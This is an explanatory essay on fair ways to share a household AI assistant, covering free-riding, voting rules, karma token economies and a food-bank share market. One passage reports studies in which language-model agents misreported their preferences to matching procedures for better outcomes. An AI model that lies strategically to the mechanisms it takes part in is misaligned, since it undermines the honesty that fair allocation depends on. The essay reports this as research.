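| Each person's best evening counts as 1 | Her special evening and 25 others | 4 evenings |
| Each person's 30 evenings together count as 1 | Her special evening and 12 others | 17 evenings |

In the first version, Chloe's ordinary evenings shrink to 0.1 each, so she seems hard to please and gets nearly all of them. Anyone could get the same result by naming one evening as extraordinarily important. The second version is much harder to exploit, but the assistant must estimate the value of future evenings. Both versions erase differences in how much people need the assistant overall, so normalisation removes Ben's 0.5 from the calculation whether it reflects pain or fussiness.

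None of these safeguards distinguishes need from temperament, so a household that wants to help Ben when he is ill has to recognise his need separately. It can agree that he should count double until he recovers. The assistant then maximises U(Ana) × U(Ben)², which gives Ben 20 of the 30 evenings and Ana 10. Equal totals gave the same division, but this one is based on an illness that the others know about, so Ben's share does not depend on how much he complains. However, he has to tell his flatmates he is ill, and they have to believe him. For needs that people would rather keep private, a budget of tokens lets them claim priority without giving a reason, though only as often as the budget allows.

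## Pretending to lose in order to be compensated

People can exaggerate what they want by rescaling their utilities or padding their requests. A rule that compensates losers also rewards people who deny having enjoyed something. Suppose all three flatmates would be happy with a comedy on Friday, but on Saturday Ana wants a thriller, Ben a western and Chloe a documentary. The assistant plans both evenings by maximin. The comedy gives everybody 1 point, and only one person can get their choice on Saturday, so the lowest total is 1 whichever film is shown that night. A tie rule then picks Ana's thriller, and Ben finishes with 1 point.

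Now suppose Ben pretends to dislike the comedy and says he would rather see a musical. Ana and Chloe still want the comedy, so the assistant shows it. Ben's recorded total after Friday is 0, so the assistant then shows the western, the only film that can raise the lowest total to 1. Ben sees two films he likes, and Ana's total is 1 instead of 2.

Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding. A person free-rides on a decision if they like an option, report that they don't, and it wins anyway. The person doesn't have to gain from the lie. The option still needs enough support from other people to win. If Ben and Chloe both report not liking the comedy, only Ana supports it, and all three may miss a film they wanted to see.

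A different tie rule would not help. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024), in *Temporal Elections*, used the same pattern of preferences to prove that no deterministic rule that always maximises the lowest total is truthful. Somebody has to lose on Saturday, and that person can gain by lying about Friday. They also considered a weaker standard, which rules out only lies that improve a person's best or worst possible result across everything the others might report. Maximin fails even this standard if people may reject every option, but passes if everybody must accept at least one option each round and the assistant breaks ties in a fixed order of people. A household can therefore prevent the most obvious lies by not accepting "none of these" as an answer.

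### Which rules are vulnerable

Lackner and colleagues proved that free-riding can succeed against every rule in two broad families except the sum. In the first family, a person's weight depends only on how often that person has won, as with 1/(1+s). In the second, the assistant sorts everybody's totals from lowest to highest and gives each position a weight. Maximin puts all the weight on the lowest position, and leximin gives each position far more weight than the next one up. Both families include rules that plan all the rounds together and rules that decide one round at a time.

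The proof for the first family needs only four people. They all want option A in round 1. In round 2, persons 1 and 2 want B, while persons 3 and 4 want A. Ties go to A. With the weights 1/(1+s), the two rounds go as follows.

| | Everyone is honest | Person 1 claims to want B in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A wins by 4 to 0 | A wins by 3 to 1 |
| Weights afterwards | ½ each | 1 for person 1, ½ for the others |
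| Scores in round 2 | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1½ |
| Winner of round 2 | A, after a tie | B |
| Rounds that person 1 really likes | 1 | 2 |

Other rules in the family may lower a person's weight later, say at the k-th win. The proof then puts k unanimous rounds before the contested one. By the contested round, every honest person's weight has dropped, but the liar has only k − 1 recorded wins and so keeps a higher weight. Under the sum, weights never drop, so a false loss in one round has no effect on the next.

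The trick also works outside these two families. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, applied it to Perpetual Phragmén, a rule that divides a load of 1 for each decision among the people who wanted it and favours those with the lightest loads. If all three flatmates vote honestly for the comedy, each carries 1/3. If Ben pretends not to want it, Ana and Chloe carry 1/2 each and he carries nothing, so he wins on Saturday. Leaving unanimous decisions out of the record doesn't prevent this either, because Ben's false objection stops the decision from being unanimous.

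Lying can help someone only in later rounds. Borodin and Lueger proved that, under a large class of compensating weights, nobody can get a better result in the current round by misreporting their preferences. If Ben withdraws support from a film he likes, he can only hurt its chances, and if he adds support for one he dislikes, he can only help it win. Someone who cares only about tonight's film, perhaps because they expect to move out tomorrow, therefore has no reason to lie.

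Free-riding can also weaken what a rule guarantees to others. Perpetual Phragmén ensures that if Ana and Ben agree on all twelve evenings, at least one of them likes the film on at least eight. If Ben hides his agreement, the rule treats Ana as a minority of one and guarantees her a film she likes on only four evenings, though she may well get more.

### When the lie backfires

If the assistant plans all the rounds together by leximin, free-riding can never leave the free-rider worse off. If Ben denies liking the comedy, his recorded total falls by exactly 1 in every plan that includes it, and no other total changes. Because leximin puts the lowest totals first, an assistant that would not give up one of Ben's evenings for somebody else at his true total will not do so when his total looks lower.

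Rules that decide one round at a time lack this protection, because an early win can change who needs help later. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five people, who here are the three flatmates and two friends, Dev and Eli. The assistant picks the film that makes the lowest running total as high as possible, and ties go to the thriller.

| | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Evening 4 | Evening 5 |
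|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe wants | Documentary | Thriller | Documentary | Documentary | Documentary |
| Dev wants | Documentary | Thriller | Thriller | Documentary | Thriller |
| Eli wants | Documentary | Thriller | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary |
| Ana and Ben want | Thriller | Thriller | Documentary | Thriller | Documentary |
| Film if Chloe is honest | Thriller | Thriller | Thriller | Documentary | Documentary |
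| Film if she disowns the thriller on evening 2 | Thriller | Thriller | Documentary | Thriller | Thriller |

If Chloe is honest, she is the only person in last place after three evenings, so the assistant picks her film on the fourth. The documentary on the fifth then brings everybody to 3 points.

If Chloe pretends she didn't like the second film, her recorded total after two evenings is 0, and she gets her documentary a day earlier. But she, Dev and Eli are then tied for the lowest recorded total. No film on the fourth or fifth evening pleases all three, so no choice can raise that total, and the tie rule selects thrillers on both evenings. Chloe finishes with 2 points instead of 3, Dev with 2 and Eli with 1. Ana and Ben finish with 4 each.

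To find out how often this happens, Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 series in which 20 people made 20 decisions with four options each. They placed the people at random in a square once, then placed new options at random for every decision. Each person approved of the nearest option and any other at most 20 per cent further away. The researchers then tried every possible case of one person free-riding on one decision.

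They defined a person's risk as the share of cases in which the lie lowered the person's true total, out of all the cases in which it changed that total. The average risk was 3.7 per cent with the weights 1/(1+s) and 17.2 per cent with leximin applied round by round. So when the lie made a difference, it helped about 96 per cent of the time under the first rule and 83 per cent under the second. Rules closer to the sum gave people fewer chances to gain or lose by free-riding.

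Lying led to about 26 gains for each loss under the weights and five for each loss under leximin, which are good odds for someone who doesn't mind lying. Lackner and colleagues still conclude that the risk of a loss makes free-riding less tempting than it looks. Their simulations covered only single lies, and a person who lied repeatedly might do better or worse. In a small group, a stronger deterrent, which Lackner and colleagues also mention, is that the others may notice the lie, for example if Ben says he hates comedies but visibly enjoys one.

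### Planning the lie

A free-rider has to work out a lie's later effects to know whether it will be beneficial. Lackner and colleagues proved that this is hard in general. For most rules that plan all the rounds together, finding the winner is NP-hard, and even for a voter who knows the winner, it is NP-hard to decide whether that option would still win without the voter's support. Rules that decide round by round are easy to simulate, but for many of them, including the one with weights 1/(1+s), it is also NP-hard to determine whether any combination of lies would benefit the free-rider.

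This gives three flatmates little protection. If Ben's only choice each evening is whether to tell the truth or disown the likely winner, he has 1,024 possible plans for ten evenings, and a laptop can test them all almost instantly. Elkind and colleagues showed that even the hard problem of finding the best maximin plan is manageable when there are few people, however many rounds there are. Lackner and colleagues point out that modern solvers often cope with NP-hard problems. They add that free-riding appeals mainly because it is simple, and that anyone able to solve hard problems could also use more elaborate lies.

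Capable AI models probably remove most of the remaining effort, since Ben could ask one to write the program that tests his plans. This is an inference, as the closest studies concern other tasks. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents reported their preferences to procedures that matched them with partners. With full information and a simple procedure, the agents that lied got partners they preferred. Under a more complicated procedure, lying often left them worse off. The results do not show whether these agents misunderstood the rules or overthought their strategy.

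Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues designed a test of 600 small elections in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026). In each election, a program checks every possible ballot to find the best lie. They have published the design but no scores for language models. They also describe an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. Some voting rules were much harder for the networks to exploit than others.

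*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) argues that the main difficulty in manipulation is learning what other people want, rather than the computation. This is a real obstacle in a large electorate, but flatmates know each other's tastes, and an assistant that shows everyone's requests on a common list reveals the rest. Ben cannot know which films will be on offer next month, however much computing power he has. Uncertainty about the future and the risk of discovery therefore protect a household better than computational hardness does.

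### Turns that ignore what people say

A household might look for a rule under which honesty always pays. For a single decision, a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 leaves very little choice. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, state it for decisions with at least three possible outcomes, where people may have any utilities and the rule may draw lots. Suppose the rule meets two conditions:

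- Honest reporting is always the best strategy for everyone, whatever the others report.
- The rule never picks an outcome if another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody.

Then the rule is a random dictatorship. It draws one person with fixed probabilities and does what that person wants most. If that person has several equal favourites, it draws a second person to choose among them, and so on. A rule that serves the greatest reported need fails the first condition, because everyone has a reason to exaggerate theirs.

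Rotation replaces the lottery with a calendar. On Ben's evening, an honest answer gets him his favourite film. On the other evenings his answer changes nothing, and it never affects when his next turn comes, so he cannot gain by pretending to have lost. Borodin and Lueger proved that this form of rotation is fully truthful. It also becomes proportional in the long run. After q complete cycles, every group that agrees has at least q/(q+1) of the satisfied evenings that Perpetual Phragmén would guarantee it. That fraction is 91 per cent after ten cycles, which take three people 30 film nights. Borodin and Lueger suspect that no rule can be truthful and fully proportional from the start, but nobody has proved this for repeated decisions.

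However, rotation misses compromises and ignores urgent needs. Economists usually escape Hylland's theorem by charging money, so that claiming an urgent need costs something. Elokda and colleagues argue that people often reject this as unfair because the rich can pay more easily. They cite New York, where the economist William Vickrey conceived congestion pricing in 1952 but Manhattan began charging drivers only in 2025, at a peak price of $9 instead of the planned $15. If flatmates had to pay for the robot's time, Ana would get it whenever she earned more than the others. Token budgets also charge people, but in tokens that everyone receives in equal amounts.

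### Watching what people do

An assistant could also stop asking and infer preferences from behaviour. This doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose the assistant sets the living-room temperature to the average of what the three flatmates choose for their own bedrooms. Ana and Chloe choose 21 degrees, and Ben prefers 19. If he sets his bedroom to 19, the living room will be at 20.3. To get 19, he has to choose

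3 × 19 − 21 − 21 = 15 degrees.

Fickinger and colleagues derived the same calculation for a common method of learning from demonstrations, in which a robot tries to match the average of the behaviour it has seen. They proved that the best misleading demonstration is quick to compute, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent manipulation here either. In their experiments on a small grid, a simulated person did best by behaving honestly when the other person had similar tastes, but by exaggerating when their tastes were quite different.

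But Ben now has to sleep at 15 degrees. Acting out a false preference can make a person worse off in a way that merely stating one does not, and Fickinger and colleagues showed that honesty becomes the best strategy once this loss is large enough. Suppose a robot watches each flatmate choose a dinner many times and then cooks one meal for everyone, based on the dinner each person chose most often. Ben's favourite is worth 10 points to him and his second choice 9. To mislead the robot, he must eat something other than his favourite at least half the time, so he loses at least half a point per dinner on average. The shared meal can be worth at most 10 points to him, so after more than 20 dinners he must lose more than he can gain.

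If the robot then cooks a hundred shared meals, Ben has far more to gain, and the learning period would have to be correspondingly longer. It must also be longer for people nearly indifferent between their two best options, because they lose hardly anything by acting as if they preferred the second-best one.

Fickinger and colleagues measured the effect in a vote with three people and three options, where each person's utilities add up to 1 and ties are broken at random. Suppose the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ana, and the other two people vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice secures 0.4, so she gains by lying. If she also consumed the option she voted for, honesty would be better, because it would bring her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while lying would bring 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80.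 Across all possible utilities, a person could have reason to vote strategically in a third of cases when only the result counted, but in only a ninth when consuming the chosen option counted as much as the result.

The same logic applies to free-riding. If the assistant counts a film as a win for everyone who stays to watch it, Ben must leave the room to appear to have lost. He gives up the comedy to get the western and finishes with 1 point, the same as if he had been honest. This protection disappears if the assistant learns from ratings or clicks, which people can fake without giving anything up. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016 that learned from messages on Twitter. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to post racist comments. The researchers suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts,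 where posting such messages has consequences.

Even when people behave honestly, the assistant may learn too little about their preferences. Suppose three dishes are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle dish has the highest total value, 0.8, but the assistant would never see either of them choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people choose repeatedly but granting each option only once. Someone who prefers to get good things sooner then chooses the options in order of preference, so the assistant learns that Ana and Ben both rank the middle dish second.

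## Budgets of tokens, votes and claims

Ben's false objection to the comedy works because he gives up nothing by making it. A budget gives each person an equal number of tokens, votes or claims to spend over many rounds, so insisting tonight would leave Ben with fewer for later. Each person only has to decide whether tonight matters more to them than some later evening, so nobody has to judge whether Ana's need is greater than Ben's.

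Elokda and colleagues give an example with two days and one token per person. Each day, the service has room for half the people, and only those who get it give up their token. Each person is equally likely each day to have a high need, worth H if served, or a low need, worth L. For someone whose need is low on the first day, saving the token compares worst with spending it if nobody else bids that day and everybody bids the next. Spending it then brings L for certain. Saving it brings a one-in-two chance of a service worth (H + L)/2 on average, so the expected value of saving is (H + L)/4. If H is more than three times L, this is still more than L, so the best plan on the first day is to bid only if one's need is high, whatever the others do.

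### A week in a karma economy

A fixed stock of tokens eventually runs out. A karma economy avoids this by recycling the tokens, which people cannot buy or sell for money. For a single service, each round has four steps:

1. Everyone bids any number of tokens up to their balance.
2. The highest bidder gets the service.
3. The winner pays the bid.
4. The assistant shares out the payment equally among everybody, including the winner.

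The total number of tokens therefore never changes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe start the week with 6 tokens each. On an urgent evening, each of them bids 6 tokens for the robot, or all they have if they have fewer. On an ordinary evening, they bid 3. Ties go to whoever has the most tokens.

| Evening | Urgent for | Bids (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Winner | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana | 6, 3, 3 | Ana | 2, 8, 8 |
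| Tuesday | Ana and Ben | 2, 6, 3 | Ben | 4, 4, 10 |
| Wednesday | Nobody | 3, 3, 3 | Chloe | 5, 5, 8 |
| Thursday | Chloe | 3, 3, 6 | Chloe | 7, 7, 4 |
| Friday | Ben and Chloe | 3, 6, 4 | Ben | 9, 3, 6 |
| Saturday | Ana | 6, 3, 3 | Ana | 5, 5, 8 |
| Sunday | Nobody | 3, 3, 3 | Chloe | 6, 6, 6 |

Ana could not compete on Tuesday because she had spent her tokens on Monday. Over the week, each person spent 12 tokens and got 12 back. Ana and Ben each bought two urgent evenings, while Chloe bought one urgent evening and two ordinary ones. If an urgent evening is worth 5 points and an ordinary one 1, Ana, Ben and Chloe gained 10, 10 and 7 points. Strict rotation starting with Ana would have given them 7, 10 and 2.

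### Why karma can maximise Nash welfare

Elokda and colleagues argue that a karma economy can maximise Nash welfare in the long run. Suppose the price of an evening settles. Each flatmate gets back a third of all payments, so over time each can buy a third of the evenings and does best to buy the most urgent ones. If Ben tripled all his numbers, he would still buy the same evenings, so he gains nothing by exaggerating, just as rescaling leaves the ranking by Nash welfare unchanged.

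With several services, the argument relies on shadow prices. A service's shadow price is how much the best achievable welfare would rise if slightly more of that service were available. When Nash welfare is at its maximum, the services each person receives usually have the same total value at these prices. If everyone has the same token income and token prices are proportional to shadow prices, each person can therefore afford exactly the services they receive in that outcome, and nothing else they can afford would suit them better.

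Elokda and colleagues calculated the best outcome for 9,000 commuters sharing a motorway's priority lanes. All the commuters had the same average urgency, but for some it was always moderate and for others it was occasionally very high. Maximising the sum of utilities kept the first group out of the priority lanes entirely. Maximising Nash welfare gave that group fewer of the best departure times and more of the other times.

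The argument depends on a condition that Elokda and colleagues call Nash balance. Nobody can use the robot on more urgent evenings than they have. If this limit restricts some people more than others, the best outcome no longer costs everyone the same. Suppose Ana values each of 100 evenings at 1, while Ben values 25 of them at 10 and the rest at 1.

| | Ana's evenings | Ben's evenings | Ana's points | Ben's points | Product |
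|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karma equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 50 | 275 | 13,750 |
| Highest Nash welfare | 75 | 25 | 75 | 250 | 18,750 |

No budget of this kind could produce the second outcome, because Ben would get more evenings by claiming to be urgent more often. Nash balance does hold when the service is so scarce that everybody gets it only at their highest level of urgency.

The theorem also assumes that urgency varies independently between people and from round to round, that people are very patient, and that no single bidder can move the price. In a flat of three, every bid affects the price, so the theorem is only a rough guide there. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proves that an equilibrium exists in a more detailed model of large populations.

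### Votes and claims that run out

People can also use tokens to influence shared decisions. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, in which each member of a committee gets a stock of votes for a series of decisions and may cast several on a single decision. Suppose each flatmate has three votes for three film nights. If Ana and Ben cast one vote each every evening, Chloe can save hers for the documentary she most wants to see and win by 3 to 2. But if they guess which evening she has chosen, they can beat her with two votes each and still win the other two evenings.

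In the laboratory study *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (2006), Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that people cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, but did not follow the strategies game theory prescribes. The groups still did nearly as well as the theory predicted, so people can benefit from storable votes without being expert strategists.

Storable votes do not prevent free-riding. If Ben expects Ana and Chloe to vote for the comedy he also wants, he can save his votes for Saturday. Token schemes can reduce this problem by charging the people who benefit. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) adapts payment rules from money auctions so that whenever the group provides a shared good, people together pay at least one token. Such a rule still depends on knowing who benefits, and Ben may deny that he does.

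Linked decisions ration claims instead of votes. In a scheme that Jackson and Sonnenschein published in 2007, each person may report each level of need only as often as it is expected to occur. If a third of Ana's evenings are urgent, she may say "urgent" ten times in thirty evenings. Elokda and colleagues explain that, with enough rounds, each person does nearly as well as possible by being as truthful as the quota allows, provided that the others are too. The outcome can then come close to that of any efficient rule the group chooses, including always serving the greater need, which fails when claims are unlimited.

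The quota fits Ana's needs better over a long series. In thirty evenings, the number of her urgent evenings typically differs from the quota of ten by two or three, so she has to hide some needs or invent some. In 300 evenings, it typically differs from the expected hundred by about eight, which is a much smaller proportion.

The assistant must also know in advance how often each person's needs will be urgent, and Ana has a reason to overstate how often hers will be. Karma requires no such forecast and can continue indefinitely. Someone who wastes their tokens gets more whenever another person spends some.

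### What one person can secure

Equilibrium results assume that everyone plays well. A household may care more about what Ana can secure if the others bid foolishly or even conspire against her. Researchers compare this with her ideal utility, which is what she would gain from having her favourite third of the evenings without competition. In a group of n equal people, each person's ideal utility is what they would gain from their favourite 1/n of the rounds.

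No rule can guarantee everyone their full ideal, because people sometimes need the robot on the same evening. Suppose each of three flatmates independently has a one-in-three chance of needing it on any evening. The chance that at least one of them needs it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent, so on average they can get at most 70 per cent of their ideal. With n flatmates who each have a one-in-n chance, this limit falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as n grows.

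According to *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025), Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer showed that a person can secure half the ideal in an auction with artificial credits. The strategy is simple: bid a fixed amount in the rounds one values most, as often as one's share allows. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, report that bidding random amounts raised this to 59 per cent. They then reached 62.5 per cent with a method that needs no bids at all. People only say whether they want the service, and the assistant picks one of them at random. If k people ask, the winner pays

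(8/3) × k/(k + 1) tokens.

For 90 evenings, each flatmate starts with 30 tokens. The winner pays 1.33 if nobody else asks, 1.78 if two people ask and 2 if all three do. If Ana asks only on her best third of evenings, either she never runs out of tokens, or the others make her pay so much that she does. A higher price uses up the others' budgets sooner, which helps her in the first case, but it also uses up hers sooner. The factor 8/3 balances the two cases, and in both she wins at least five eighths of her share, or about 19 evenings. This minimum holds on average over a long series, but over only 90 evenings she could fall noticeably below it.

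A rule without tokens can do nearly as well. In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023) studied a rule that, like Balanced Like, serves whoever has received least so far among those who ask. When n people have equal shares, it guarantees each of them at least 1/(2 − 1/n) of their ideal whatever the others do, which is 60 per cent for three people.

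The proof depends on counting the evenings on which Ana is blocked, meaning she would not get the robot if she asked. Under this rule, the others can block her on at most two evenings for every one she wins. Let x be the fraction of evenings on which she is blocked. If she asks on a random third of evenings, she wins (1 − x)/3 of all evenings. So x is at most 2(1 − x)/3, and hence at most 2/5. She therefore wins at least a fifth of all evenings, or 60 per cent of the third she wanted.

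She can often secure more by asking more often. If her values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Fikioris and colleagues' formula implies that she should ask on the 62 per cent of evenings she values most, which secures 69 per cent of her ideal. In a group of 200, someone with the same spread of values can secure 90 per cent by asking in a tenth of the rounds. The guarantee also holds at every point in the series, to within a constant, so the household can start again when somebody moves in.

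These guarantees weaken when needs are predictable. If Ana's urgent evenings come in runs, the others can notice a run and ask more often during it. The guarantees also weaken when one task takes many rounds. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) proves that, in this case, no method without money can guarantee everybody more than half their ideal.

People usually do better than these worst cases if everyone plays well. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) shows that a group at equilibrium in one credit auction gets at least 78 per cent of the best possible total.

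### A token market for food banks

Feeding America, a US charity that distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks, has used such a system since 2005. Before that it kept a queue, with the food bank that had been offered the least relative to local poverty at the front. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) reports that the charity could offer a truckload to only one food bank at a time, and each had four to six hours to answer. The charity also knew little about what the food banks already had, and once offered potatoes to Idaho's food bank, which had a warehouse full of them.

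Prendergast helped to design the replacement. Twice a day, food banks place sealed bids for truckloads in a currency called shares, and the highest bidder pays its bid. Every night the charity redistributes the shares spent that day, giving more to areas with greater need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares, several can bid jointly for one truck, and a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody wants.

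The table combines figures from Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, and from Prendergast's 2016 draft of that article.

| | Queue | Share market |
|---|---|---|
| Food received by a food bank with 10 per cent more need | 10 per cent more | 4.3 per cent more |
| Pounds per client at small and large food banks | About equal | 72 per cent more at small ones |
| Donations for the charity to allocate | 200 to 220 million pounds a year | Over 100 million pounds more |

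Large food banks, which often had other donors, bought less food but of more desirable kinds, or left shares unspent. Small food banks could therefore get ordinary food for few shares. Prendergast estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million in transport. Donations also began to increase within months of the change, but this is harder to attribute to the market because there was no comparison group.

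In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used later bidding data to simulate both systems. He estimates that the market raised welfare by the same amount as supplying 32.7 per cent more food would have, and left 87.9 per cent of food banks better off. About 36 per cent of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and about 48 per cent came from offering many loads at once (batching), which a household can do without tokens.

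The market was still running in late 2025. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describes the same daily redistribution, and KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) reports a winning bid of 3,000 shares for a truckload of snacks.

### Unequal needs and unspent tokens

Equal budgets disadvantage people who need help more often. Suppose Ben is ill and urgently needs the robot on 60 of 90 evenings, while Ana and Chloe each need it on 15 others. In a karma equilibrium, each person gets 30 evenings. Ben goes without the robot on half of the evenings when he urgently needs it, while Ana and Chloe spend their spare tokens on evenings when they have little use for it.

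The household can solve this by giving Ben a larger share of the redistributed tokens. He would need a two-thirds share to get all 60 evenings. Feeding America likewise bases budgets on need, and set up a committee that could raise a food bank's measured need by up to 50 per cent for up to three years.

People may also spend their budgets badly. According to Prendergast, small food banks were slow to learn how to bid and left shares unspent in the first six months. Only 4 per cent of winning bids involved borrowing in the first 18 months, compared with about 11 per cent later. The food banks had staff and three months of practice on a trial version, so flatmates might well take as long to learn.

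Saving tokens can make sense. Some food banks built up large balances because they had plenty of food from other donors, and their restraint lowered prices for the rest. Saving is riskier in a small group. Suppose Chloe wants the robot only in mid-afternoon, when nobody else does. She pays almost nothing and collects a third of whatever Ana and Ben spend on evenings, so she ends up with most of the tokens. The others can then afford only low bids, and if she ever wants evenings, she can outbid them for many in a row. Elokda and colleagues mention the remedy of giving no more tokens to anyone whose balance has reached a cap.

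Chloe's case also raises the question of whether one budget should cover everything. Elokda and colleagues prove that if a combined economy for two services has an equilibrium, everyone does at least as well in it as in two separate economies. People can give up some of a service they care little about for more of one they value. But the proof assumes they judge their own interests well. The paper's counterexample is a poor family that accepts a colder home in exchange for faster travel and later falls ill. A household might therefore keep heating out of the budget that covers film nights.

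### Promises that end at always or never

Without using tokens, an assistant could promise Ana more service later if she gives way now. In *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2020) worked out the best way to do this for one provider and one person. In their model, the person always likes being served, but serving them is worthwhile only when their need is high, and only they know when that is.

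In the best scheme, the person is entitled to a number of services in a row, without having to prove need. Each claim uses up one service. Each pass adds just enough services to the end of the run that someone with a low need is indifferent between claiming and passing. At first this works perfectly, because the person claims when the need is high and passes when it is low. But in the long run the entitlement almost certainly either falls to zero or becomes unlimited, so the provider either never serves the person again or always does, regardless of need.

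The cause is that postponed promises have to grow, because people value later service less. In one of Guo and Hörner's examples, a service is worth 0.6 when the need is high and 0.4 when it is low, it costs 0.5, and 60 per cent of needs are high. People value the next round at 95 per cent of the current one. Let U be the current value of everything promised, averaged over rounds. While the scheme works as intended, the expected value after the next round is

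(U − 0.018)/0.95.

On average, a promise of 0.36 stays the same, one of 0.40 grows to 0.402, and one of 0.32 shrinks to 0.318. Once chance moves a promise away from 0.36, the gap tends to widen every round.

If h and l are the values of a service at high and low need and c is its cost, the odds of ending at "never" rather than "always" are

(c − l)/l to (h − c)/h.

In the example, the odds are 0.25 to 0.167, so the person ends up with nothing 60 per cent of the time and unlimited service 40 per cent of the time. The odds don't depend on how patient people are or how often their need is high. The extremes come sooner when needs persist, as in an illness, because somebody with a low need today expects a low need tomorrow, and the assistant must promise them more in return for passing.

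Guo and Hörner assume that the provider always keeps its promises, but flatmates would surely renegotiate before accepting that Ana could never use the robot again. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) studies promises to several people and finds methods that approach the best allocation, so not every scheme of promises fails. Karma protects someone who has no tokens by giving them a share of the next payment. A household that uses promises could protect people similarly by setting a minimum and a maximum on what anyone is owed.

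### Letting the assistant keep the accounts

Few people would want to bid for a robot every evening. Elokda and colleagues suggest that people could instead tell a central program how urgent each occasion is, and the program would bid for them. Reporting urgency honestly is then nearly optimal in a large population, but this is not guaranteed for a group as small as three flatmates. A program could also learn to bid from experience. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) adapts such learning methods from money auctions to karma.

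Feeding America also offered to have an employee bid on a food bank's behalf. According to Prendergast's 2016 draft, food banks used this offer only for short periods, such as when a director was on holiday. They may have trusted their own judgement more, or found that bidding took little effort.

A household will probably find it easier to avoid bids. The methods of Lin and colleagues and Fikioris and colleagues need only a yes or no from each person, and the assistant can do the rest. *Credit Fairness* (2026) calculates credits from what people ask for and what they receive. Positive credits are claims on future service, and negative credits are obligations. Suppose each flatmate is entitled to two hours a day. Someone with positive credits who asks for at least two hours must get at least two, while someone one credit in debt is guaranteed only one hour. The total number of credits can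 never rise.

The assistant could also infer urgency from people's messages, but this would again favor people who word their requests insistently. A budget limits this advantage, because if the assistant mistakes Ben's tone for urgency, it spends his tokens and he has fewer left for evenings that matter. But Ben then loses tokens because of the assistant's mistake, so the assistant should ask before it spends much of anyone's budget, and let people see their balance and how their tokens were spent.

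## How people judge a robot that serves them unequally

A person can feel cheated by an assistant even when it follows a provably fair rule. Researchers have studied these reactions mostly with short games in which a machine gives one player more turns or more help than another.

### A guaranteed minimum of turns

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that doesn't know how skilled its teammates are. To find out, it has to give everyone some turns, but each turn for a weaker player may lower the team's score. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must decide how often to try each of several slot machines with unknown payouts.

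A standard solution gives the next turn to the player with the highest value of

average score so far + 2·√(ln T / n),

where T is the number of turns in the whole game and n is the number this player has had. The second term allows for uncertainty. It is large for somebody the robot has hardly tried and shrinks as that person plays. In a long game, the weaker players eventually get hardly any turns.

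To prevent this, Claure and colleagues guaranteed each player a minimum share of the turns, v. The algorithm divides the game into blocks of 1/v turns and reserves one turn in each block for every player. The formula allocates only the remaining turns.

| Guaranteed share | Turns in a block | Reserved turns | Turns the formula decides | Most that one player can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 75 per cent |
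| 33 per cent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50 per cent |

No player is ever more than one turn short of the guaranteed number. If a household guaranteed each of three flatmates a fifth of the robot's evenings, the algorithm would reserve three evenings in every five and give the other two to whoever made the best use of them. The researchers proved that the algorithm's average loss per turn, compared with a planner who knows everyone's skill and keeps the same reservations, shrinks toward zero over time.

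In a test of the three guarantees, 282 people played Tetris online in pairs. Each pair shared one board and tried to get a high team score. Each game had 30 turns, and in each turn one player placed seven blocks. Afterwards the players rated the system's fairness and their trust in it from 1 to 7.

The weaker player in each pair trusted the system more with a 33 per cent guarantee than with a 25 per cent guarantee (p = 0.037, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 4 per cent of the time). Trust was also higher with 50 per cent than with 25 per cent, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061).

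Ratings of fairness did not differ significantly between the three guarantees. But under the 25 per cent guarantee, weaker players rated their own treatment lower (3.97) than stronger players rated theirs (4.82). One participant noticed that the better player got more turns and commented, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

The researchers expected equal turns to lower the team's score but found no significant difference. The median score was highest with equal turns. Weaker players seemed to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, and the researchers suggest that these players may have put in less effort.

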